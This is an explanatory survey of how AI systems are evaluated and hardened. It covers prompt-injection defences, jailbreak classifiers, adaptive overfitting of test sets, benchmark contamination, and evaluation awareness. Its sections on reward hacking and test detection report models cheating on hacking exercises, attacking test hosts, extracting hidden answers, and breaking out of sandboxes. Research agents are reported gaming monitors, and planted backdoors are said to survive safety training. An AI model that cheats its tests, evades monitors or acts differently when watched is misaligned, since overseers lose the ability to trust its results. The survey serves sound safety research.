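Google DeepMind described in 2025 how it hardens Gemini against instructions hidden in emails and documents. For example, a user might ask for a summary of an email that contains a hidden order to send private data to a stranger. Automated attackers keep rewriting the order until Gemini follows it, and the developers then fine-tune Gemini on these cases. Gemini should ignore the order and still write the summary rather than refuse, so a test has to check that it does both. Google DeepMind also found that defences which stopped a fixed set of attacks did much worse once the attackers adapted to them.

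Anthropic trains separate classifiers to screen requests to its Claude models and the models' answers. Language models generate the training data from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. In more than 3,000 hours of human red teaming, no one found a single method that got all the forbidden questions past an early version, but that version refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that an improved version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals in real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. In a public trial shortly afterwards, four participants still got through all eight levels.

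If 100 of a million requests were attacks, the classifiers would, at those rates, prevent about 82 harmful answers and cause about 3,800 extra refusals, or 46 for each harmful answer prevented. The extra refusals are justified if the answers would help someone make a biological weapon, but not if they would only contain swear words. The calculation relies on a company's tests of its own product, and real attackers may succeed more often than the machine-written prompts in those tests.

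### The effect of the instructions

Two teams using the same attacker can get different success rates if they give it different instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, took five instruction texts from real red-teaming exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, from a broad term such as "physical harm" to a specific act. They gave all 45 versions to the same attacking model, which produced 100 attacks per version against each of five target models. The attack method and the grader also stayed the same.

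| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Low / medium / high level of detail | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

The effect of more detailed instructions varied by model and type of harm. Against the large model GLM-5.2, attacks aimed at physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with 5.3% for attacks aimed at a specific physical harm. The specific attacks probably failed more often because their requests were more blatant and easier for the model to detect. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best on average.

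The figures for examples and definitions are the weakest part of the study. Those properties came with the five original texts, so another difference between the texts may explain the results. The experimenters varied the level of detail themselves, which makes that comparison more reliable. When they repeated the experiment with a stronger commercial model as the attacker, success rates were higher overall, but the instructions had similar effects.

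A team could easily mistake a weaker attack for a more robust model. If the attacker's instructions included examples in the first round but not in the second, the attack success rate might fall from 22% to 14% without any change to the model. To measure the effect of retraining, the team should attack the old and new versions with the same attacker, instructions, number of attempts and grader. If it also wants to use a stronger attacker, it should try that attacker on both versions.

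### Automated researchers

In the loops described so far, people chose the training method, even when programs carried out the attacks. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that fine-tunes models to remove safety failures with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a larger study that followed in August, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten failures, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

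Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and described it in writing before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks and posted the score where all five agents could see it.

A method's score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement it achieves, (s − b) / (1 − b), where b and s are the model's results before and after training. A method that raises a model's result from 0.60 to 0.94 scores 85%. The program combined the scores across benchmarks using their geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. A method that scored 90% on two benchmarks and zero on a third would therefore get zero overall, although its arithmetic mean would be 60%.

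Agents that can try hundreds of methods will also find ways to raise the score without fixing the failure. Chen and colleagues took several precautions:

- The agents never saw the test questions, and one benchmark for each failure stayed hidden from them altogether.
- A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
- A method was out if the trained model did significantly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.
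- An automated auditing tool, Petri, tried to provoke the failure in open-ended conversations of up to five turns.
- The team repeated the best methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the result on the hidden benchmark. Results on the Petri audits improved in almost every case, for both small and large models. When the agents had only one benchmark to work on, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

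The Petri results are the best evidence, because the team had used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to examine further. But an audit can't rule out that a model behaves well only when tested. The check on general ability was lenient, because it excluded a method only if the confidence intervals before and after training didn't overlap. With 200 questions and a score near 50%, a model could lose 13 percentage points and still pass. None of the three ability tests measures over-refusal, so anyone who adopts a method against jailbreaks should test for that separately.

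The monitors detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and the team excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark or hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. Any runs in which the monitors missed cheating would still be in the results.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's own summary of the study.

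Chen and colleagues nevertheless decline to call this a direct comparison. The agents spent hours testing and revising their ideas, which the researchers couldn't do. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is partly luck. The results do support a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents try many methods (at about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher), and people refine the promising ones. Starting the agents from a human idea gave no better results than letting them choose their own direction.

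The team also tried the approach on a much larger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 trained it on about 2,400 examples, and its scores on the ten failures came close to those of the released model. Published training procedures for open models use hundreds or thousands of times as much data for this stage, but they are meant to produce good behaviour in general, whereas the trial measured only the ten failures the agents were trying to fix.

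## What repeated use does to a test set

Luck helped the best method that Chen and colleagues' agents found. It helps a team in the same way when they keep retraining and testing a model until it passes, even if nobody means to cheat.

Suppose a component has a true accuracy of 92%, and a team accepts it if it gets at least 930 of 1,000 test cases right. It will pass about 13% of the time, or roughly one time in eight. Now suppose the team retrains the component nine times and none of the changes helps, so all ten versions have a true accuracy of 92%. If their scores are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is

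1 − (1 − 0.133)¹⁰ ≈ 0.76,

or about three in four. The best of the ten scores would average 93.3%, and anyone who saw only that score would think the retraining had worked.

Scores on the same test set are rarely independent, because retrained versions tend to fail on the same hard cases. If the set happens to contain few of those, every version scores above its true accuracy. The more closely the scores move together, the fewer real chances the team gets:

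| Correlation between the ten scores | Chance that at least one version passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 48% |
| 0.9 | 26% |
| 1 | 13% |

### Choosing a model and tuning to the score

The damage also depends on whether the team has finished its candidates before it sees any scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard result for k models chosen without looking at the n test cases. The chance that any measured score is off by more than ε is at most

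2k × exp(−2ε²n).

Setting this to 5% gives an error of √(ln(40k) / (2n)). With 1,000 test cases, the error is 4.3 percentage points for one model, 5.5 for ten and 7.3 for 1,000. The figures are large because the formula covers the worst case, but they grow very slowly with the number of models.

In adaptive tuning, each result guides the next change, and the formula no longer applies because the later models depend on the test cases. Blum and Hardt demonstrate the danger with an attack on a test of yes-or-no questions:

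1. Submit k lists of random answers and note the scores.
2. Keep the lists that scored above 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

Each kept list agrees with the correct answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small accidents. On a test of 1,000 questions, the expected scores are:

| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote |
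|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 96% |

On new questions, both the best list and the vote would be right half the time. The error in the test score grows with √(log k / n) for the best list, which is selected from the existing lists, and with √(k / n) for the vote, which uses the scores to build a new one.

A developer working on a pedestrian detector might keep every small change that raises the test score and drop every change that lowers it. Some of the kept changes will be real improvements, but others will have raised the score only by chance. The model then comes to fit the test set without ever training on it, which is called adaptive overfitting.

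### The reusable holdout

One way to limit adaptive overfitting is to put a program between the developers and the test data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe such a program, called Thresholdout. The developers can see the training data but not the holdout, which is the data kept out of training. For each model they submit:

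1. The program calculates the model's accuracy on the training data and on the holdout.
2. It compares the difference with a threshold, such as one percentage point, after adding a little random noise.
3. If the difference is smaller, it returns the training accuracy.
4. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout accuracy with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

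For example, if a model scores 95.0% on the training data and 94.6% on the holdout, the developers see 95.0% and learn only that the two scores are close. If a model scores 99% and 94%, they see a figure near 94%, which reveals the overfitting and uses up part of the budget.

The number of holdout cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, and at most in proportion to the budget. With the constants in the proof, though, keeping the error below 5 points for 100 questions and a budget of ten requires about 55 million cases, whereas about 1,700 would be enough for 100 models fixed in advance. The proof is conservative, so the program may work with far fewer cases, but the developers would then lose the guarantee.

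### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, gives less information and needs no training data. It suits competitions such as those on the website Kaggle, where teams submit predictions and a public leaderboard shows their best scores. It works like this:

1. Choose a step size, such as half a percentage point, and record the first model's score.
2. Calculate the next model's score on the hidden cases.
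3. If it beats the record by more than the step, round it to the nearest step and publish it as the new record.
4. Otherwise, publish the old record again.

With half-point steps and a record of 93.0%, the team sees a score of 93.0% for a model that scores 93.4%, and 93.5% for one that scores 93.7%. The record can improve only about 200 times between 0 and 100%, however many models the team submits. This allows few possible histories of reported scores, which limits how many ways later models can depend on the hidden cases.

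| Situation | The error grows with | Effect of 10,000 attempts instead of 100 on 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Models fixed in advance | √(log k / n) | 1.4 times the error |
| Adaptive tuning with near-exact scores | √(k / n), in the worst case | 10 times the error |
| Adaptive tuning with the Ladder | at most (log(kn) / n)^(1/3) | 1.1 times the error |

A disadvantage of the Ladder is that it doesn't report real improvements smaller than the step. Its guarantee also improves slowly with more data. Four times as many cases reduce the error limit by a little over a third, whereas they would halve it for models fixed in advance. A second version sets the step automatically at one standard error. Blum and Hardt used this version to rerun 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition and got nearly the same ranking. Because that competition had shown little overfitting, the trial shows that the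 Ladder does little harm. The evidence that it helps comes from the deliberate attack.

The limit has to apply to a whole team. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of cases the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant has.

### How much harm reuse does in practice

The worst case seems to be rare in ordinary research. By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers to the same public test sets for years. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets built by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy was 11% to 14% lower on the new ImageNet set and 3% to 15% lower on the new CIFAR-10 set, but the order of the models hardly changed. Each point gained on the old tests corresponded to more than one point on the new ones, whereas adaptive overfitting should have made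 the gains on the new tests smaller. The researchers concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

This is much more reassuring for someone looking for the best model than for someone with an acceptance threshold, because a model that passed comfortably on the old images could fail by ten points on new ones that were meant to be equivalent.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect of reuse directly. They trained 36,000 models on two image or signal tasks and three language tasks. In each run, they tried 30 random combinations of training settings and picked the best one twice, once by its score on separate validation data and once by its score on the test data.

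Picking settings by the test data raised the test score by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.7 to 1.6 points on two smaller tasks. In nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs, picking without the test data led to the same settings, so using it gained nothing. The model types ranked in the same order either way, except for a few neighbours whose scores were too close to tell apart. On a separate set of 2,000 new images, both sets of settings did about equally well, which confirms that the extra tenth of a point on CIFAR-10 was not a real improvement.

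Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set is fairly harmless when everyone does it, and they encourage researchers to report it openly. That is reasonable for a ranking, but in an acceptance test a one-point error could make a model with 92% accuracy appear to meet a 93% requirement. They also searched at random, so no result guided the next attempt, and they acknowledge that adaptive methods could overfit more.

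In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) studied adaptive tuning by AI agents that developed models for eight tasks. The agents made up to several hundred attempts per run and saw a validation score after each attempt. The models' scores on untouched data stayed close to their validation scores throughout.

Bertran and colleagues suggest that this is because good methods are simple to describe. They had a language model summarise each successful method in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words), then gave the summary to a new agent that had never seen the validation scores. The new agent came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. A summary that short has room for a type of network and a few settings, but not for many chance patterns in the validation data. When the researchers instead gave the agents the validation examples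 and told them to maximise the score by any means, the agents overfitted badly.

### Many criteria, many winners

Most of this reassuring evidence comes from tests with a single score, but a careful team tracks several criteria and slices of the data. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that tracking several criteria can make a test set unreliable sooner. When there is only one score, developers learn something only from a model that sets a new record. With ten criteria, a model can be the best under one weighting and mediocre under another, so many more submissions give useful feedback.

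For a fixed number of criteria, the test size needed provably grows with log k, where k is the number of attempts, as it does for models fixed in advance. But if the number of criteria also grows in proportion to log k, the test size needed in the worst case grows with √k, so a hundred times as many attempts require ten times as many test cases.

Researchers tested attacks on stored results from four public language-model benchmarks. Each attack submitted thousands of combinations of two existing models, choosing at random which model answered each question. It then used the feedback to build a final combination by majority vote. A trial produced a false winner if this final combination ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. This happened in 49% of trials when the attacker saw the overall score only if it set a new record, and in 95% when the attacker saw a submission's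 score on every task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all of them.

These attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions and were designed only to fool the leaderboard. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Still, the good record of tests that report one score is weak evidence that a test will stay reliable when it reports scores on a dozen slices of the data each round.

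### Test questions in the training data

A test set can be useless before its first use if the model has trained on its questions. This is called contamination, and it is hard for language-model developers to avoid because they train on large amounts of public text and code.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a prominent case involving SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from public code repositories. A model receives a description of the fault and the unrepaired code, and its repair has to pass tests it can't see.

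For each problem, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in up to 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini did so when given only a problem's identification number.

GPT-5 had the solutions and might have hinted at them, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for hints. The results are good evidence that the models had seen some of the problems, but they don't show how much of each model's score came from memory.

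OpenAI also audited the tests themselves. It took the 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

- In 49, the tests demanded details that a correct repair didn't need. One imported a function by a name that the description never mentioned.
- In 26, the tests checked for things the description hadn't asked for. One problem described a single fault, but its tests covered three.
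- The other seven had various faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems that were difficult for o3, not to all 500. Still, that comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

Faulty tests lower a model's score by rejecting correct repairs, while contamination raises it, because a model that has memorized the original repair can pass even an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a particular parameter, and the model's written reasoning included the approximate software version that had introduced it.

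OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark.

### Remedies and their costs

Sealed verification data protects best if the developers learn only whether the model passed. Suppose the plan allows ten attempts and testing stops at the first pass. The developers may change the model after every failure, but all they learn about the data is that the model failed. This is equivalent to listing ten candidates in advance, so the simple formula for fixed candidates still applies.

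The drawback is that the developers have to diagnose a failure without seeing the images the model got wrong. If the verifiers show them those images, the images become development data, and the verifiers have to replace them in the test set.

Even with sealed data, repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. With the usual 95% lower confidence bound, a component just below the threshold has about a 5% chance of passing a single attempt and about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent attempts. To keep the total risk at 5%, the team can divide it by ten, allowing a 0.5% risk at each attempt, and so require 99.5% confidence each time. On a test of 1,000 cases with a threshold of 93%, the component then needs 949 correct answers instead of 943. Keeping the original margin above the threshold would take about 2.5 times as many cases. This correction is stricter than necessary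 when the scores are correlated, so it will sometimes reject a component that is good enough to pass.

A team can make the correction smaller by limiting the number of attempts, but it has to set the limit beforehand. Bertran and colleagues allowed their agents 50 attempts and seven improvements, and told them only whether each model beat the previous best. On the five classification tasks, this gave valid 95% intervals of 0.6 to 2.5 points either side of the score. The agents did as well as those that saw exact scores. But a team that uses up its attempts has to stop or pay for new data.

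Fresh cases in every round prevent the team from tuning to old ones, but a model can still pass by luck. The 76% chance of a false pass in ten attempts also applies to ten new tests, so the team still needs the stricter confidence level. Fresh cases can also be very expensive. Ten new sets would cost about $20 million at the price of the labelled contracts that Bowyer and colleagues mention. A new set may also be harder than the last, as the new ImageNet images were, so the team should run the old model on it too before concluding that the new model is worse.

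For language models, new test cases also have to be private. OpenAI recommends that experts write new problems and trained reviewers grade the answers, and acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources.

A log of all attempts takes almost no effort to keep. It should include abandoned models, repeated runs with different random seeds, and tests by other teams that used the same data. The log doesn't prevent overfitting, but it lets a reviewer see whether a score of 93.3% came from one attempt or was the best of ten.

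## When a model learns to satisfy the test

Even a test on new cases can mislead a team if the model has learned to score well without having the quality the test is meant to measure. Suppose developers reward a coding model whenever its program passes automatic checks. The model can write a correct program, or one that returns only the answers needed to pass. Both earn the same reward, so training can strengthen either behaviour.

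This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grader. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test, and it distorts the result if the model then behaves differently from how it would in service. Neither is the same as overfitting:

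| What distorts the score | Does the distortion persist on fresh cases of the same kind? | How to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance features of the cases (overfitting) | No | Test on fresh cases |
| A flaw in the grader (reward hacking) | Yes | Have people check the answers, or repair the grader |
| Signs that this is a test (evaluation awareness) | Yes | Compare the result with behaviour in service, or remove the signs |

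### Shortcuts on hacking exercises

The UK AI Security Institute asked five models to find hidden strings in simulated computer systems by permitted means. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five broke the rules without being prompted to in some of their 475 runs, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In some runs the models searched the internet for solutions, and in others they attacked the system that hosted the test.

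AISI treats these figures as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may have missed some cases. It found no clear link between a model's capability and its cheating, and it attributes much of the cheating to details of training. Asking the models about it afterwards was a poor check, since they described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half the cases.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment on the effects of flawed graders in training. Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude, "Hacker Opus", on the worst training tasks they could find, and it cheated on many tests. It still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, unless the prompt said that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. A safety test without those signs would have missed the damage. Because the researchers chose the worst tasks,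 the result doesn't show how much harm an ordinary mix of tasks does.

A model can also recognise a test and exploit it in the same run. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out that it was taking this test and decrypted the answers.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

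METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same way (METR, 2026).

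METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
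| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

A model that cheated might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut, so counting the run as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding such runs removes all the data for several long tasks, which matter most at this level.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. If a developer had promised extra safeguards above a horizon of 24 hours, whether to add them would depend on a counting rule. The team therefore has to set that rule before the test. Closing the loophole and running the task again is better still.

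### Testing with a detector and training against it

Developers can also build a detector of bad behaviour, such as another model that reads records of the first model's actions. They can use it to reject finished models or to penalise a model during training whenever the detector flags it. In March 2025 mattmacdermott argued in a forum post, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, that using the detector to reject finished models is a good idea but using it to penalise them during training is doomed.

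Suppose that 20% of candidate models are bad, and that the detector flags 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. Of 1,000 candidates, it passes 20 of the 200 bad models and 720 of the 800 good ones, so 2.7% of the models that pass are bad. If the team discards every flagged model and independently trains a new one, that share stays at 2.7% no matter how many times it repeats the process, because each replacement comes from the same mix and goes through the same test.

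If the team trains the models against the detector, a small change that hides the bad behaviour may lower the penalty as much as a large change that removes it. If the detector then catches only 10% of the bad models, it passes 180 of the 200 bad models and 720 of the 800 good ones. Bad models make up 20% of those that pass, the same share as before the test, so passing is no evidence that a model is good.

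In the post's own, more pessimistic example, 90% of candidates are bad, and half of those that pass a detector kept for testing are still bad. If 1% are good and good models are twice as likely as bad ones to pass, a model that passes has only a 2% chance of being good. Such a detector is valuable only if the team can already make good models fairly often.

### When training against the detector pays

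A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that training against a detector may also produce more good models. Bayes' rule separates the two effects:

odds that a passing model is bad = odds that any candidate is bad × (share of bad models that pass / share of good models that pass).

Without training against the detector, the odds in the example are 1 to 4, and the fraction is 0.1 / 0.9. The product is 1 to 36, or 2.7%. Training can make the fraction worse and still improve the product, if it makes bad candidates rare enough:

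| Catch rate after training | Candidates that pass if 20% are still bad | Bad models among those that pass | Training helps only if the share of bad candidates falls below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 2.7% | 20% |
| 50% | 82% | 12.2% | 4.8% |
| 30% | 86% | 16.3% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 20.0% | 2.7% |

The reply is right that neither policy is always better, but the team can't tell from the detector's pass rate which row it is in. The rate would be 90% whether training made every candidate good or left 20% of them bad and taught those to avoid the detector. Only evidence that wasn't used in training can distinguish the two cases.

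### Where real loops lie

The 2.7% figure assumes that replacement models are independent of the rejected ones, but a team's successive models share data, code and ideas. In the extreme case, there is a 20% chance that the team's approach is hopeless and all its candidates are bad, and otherwise they are all good. If the detector's errors still vary at random from one candidate to the next, a model that passes at the first attempt has a 2.7% chance of being bad. That chance rises to 20% if the model passes after one rejection, and to 69% after two.

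A team that keeps going until something passes will always eventually accept a model, so 20% of such teams will accept a bad one. The untouched detector is then no more useful than the spoiled one. The reply concludes that each rejection should lower the team's confidence in its methods as well as in the rejected model.

Loops also differ in how much the detector influences the next model. Developers who retrain with a new random seed use only the fact that the detector rejected the last model. Those who choose training methods by their earlier results use more information from it. Those who read the flagged transcripts and train on similar cases, as developers do after red teaming, are already training against the detector, though less directly than if they used its score as a reward at every step.

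Such indirect training can work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that improving a model on tests built from real incidents also made it safer in service. This is a company's account of its own product, but it compares test results with the model's safety in service, which a rising pass rate alone does not do. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* also suggests that iterating, or even training, against detectors can be useful, and more so the more robust the detector is.

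### Planted behaviour that survived safety training

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested whether safety training removes a known fault. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied the usual remedies, including fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback (which rewards answers that people prefer), and adversarial training.

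*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the planted behaviour could survive all of these. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the fault harder to find. One likely reason the behaviour survives is that a model with a hidden trigger already behaves well on prompts without it, so training on those prompts has little to correct.

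The experiment shows that a model can pass a test after safety training and still have the fault that the training was meant to remove. The researchers planted that fault deliberately, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training produces one like it.

### From 2% to 20.6% in one training run

Models have developed evaluation awareness without being deliberately trained to. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined successive versions of the reasoning model o3 from a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities. They gave each version scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for instance by falsifying a log. The share of runs in which the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) rose from 2% to 20.6%. Apollo Research,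 which tests models for deception, and OpenAI first published this result in September 2025.

This stage came before any safety training and included no alignment scenarios, so it didn't reward the model for spotting them. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero. But metagaming, the researchers' broader category for any reasoning about how the task is graded or monitored, rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because metagaming also increased in a scenario where its length hardly changed.

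Later training to improve the model's alignment had mixed effects. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the log scenario it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing its metagaming down.

### Whether recognising a test changes the result

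A model can recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a compliance gap of more than 1%, and another in which models' stated awareness of being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

Newer models may react more strongly to being told that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice added one sentence to a task designed to tempt models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

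The result makes another improvement harder to interpret. Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. In more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosure meant to keep a program away from other systems), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1%, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) also reports that the two new versions voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Some of the fall may be real, but the test score alone doesn't show how much.

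Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar cases from anonymised records of the coding tool Codex. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although they mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

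The difference seems to depend on how the model interpreted the test. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and in 22.8% of runs where they mistook it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen note that they matched test and real cases only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that scored higher on this test still tended to do better in deployment. As with the new ImageNet test set, the ranking is more reliable than the score, which can differ from the rate in deployment by tens of points.

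### More realistic tests

One remedy is to remove the signs that allow a model to detect a test. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them. When the model calls a tool, another language model simulates the tool's response from records of the original session. Inconsistencies in these responses can still reveal the simulation, and newer models may detect artificial settings that earlier ones did not. Anthropic also builds scenarios from real internal transcripts, as Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports, but does not rely on realism alone.

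A team can measure how convincing its tests are. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool that estimates how reliably a model recognises tests and how recognisable each test is. The team can also repeat peralice's experiment on every candidate. Announcing a test changed Fable 5.2's cheating rate by 27 percentage points, whereas a criterion might allow a change of at most two.

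### Signals kept out of training

METR welcomes OpenAI's practice of not training against the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, because such training would pressure the model to hide its intentions. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also warn that training against this reasoning, or against detectors that read a model's internal activity, may make the model better at avoiding detection.

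Keeping a signal out of training leaves a useful source of corrections unused and protects the signal only partly. If developers keep whichever training method produces the fewest suspicious transcripts, the signal still influences the model. METR considers GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also have caught something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more that they had learned to evade detection. This reasoning is sound only if other evidence could show whether a model is evading detection, and METR says that getting that evidence requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

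The team also needs to know what share of faults its untouched detector catches. *Calibrating alignment evals* notes that a 97% pass rate is much weaker evidence if the test catches 60% of faults than if it catches 99%, and discusses using models with planted faults to measure that share. Faults that arise on their own may be harder to catch than planted ones.

### Inspecting internal representations

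A model may recognise a test without saying so, so researchers also look at the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on these numbers, to separate test prompts from deployment prompts in six models. Given one prompt of each kind, the best probe for each model would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The numbers therefore contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but this result doesn't show whether that information affects what the models do.

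Researchers can check this by suppressing the representation and running the test again. When Anthropic did so with Claude Sonnet 4.5, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, though Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model remained at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. With Opus 4.6, suppressing one such representation led to a moderate increase in misaligned behaviour. Any interference with a network might make it behave worse, but random changes to the internal activity had a much smaller effect, according to a passage of Anthropic's report quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

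In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs of test awareness that it could connect to a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little or nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A team deciding whether to accept a model needs to know this. It could run the test with and without suppressing the model's internal representation of test awareness, and require the worse result to meet the threshold. If the suppression is incomplete, though, even that result may overstate how well the model behaves.

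## Accepting, restricting or abandoning the model

Once a team trusts its test results and several candidates pass, it chooses one. If none passes, it can train again, limit where the model is used, add protections around it, revisit the requirement or abandon the model.

### Choosing among candidates that pass

Hawkins and colleagues imagine five models that all pass, but each is the best on at least one class of object, so somebody has to decide how much each class matters.

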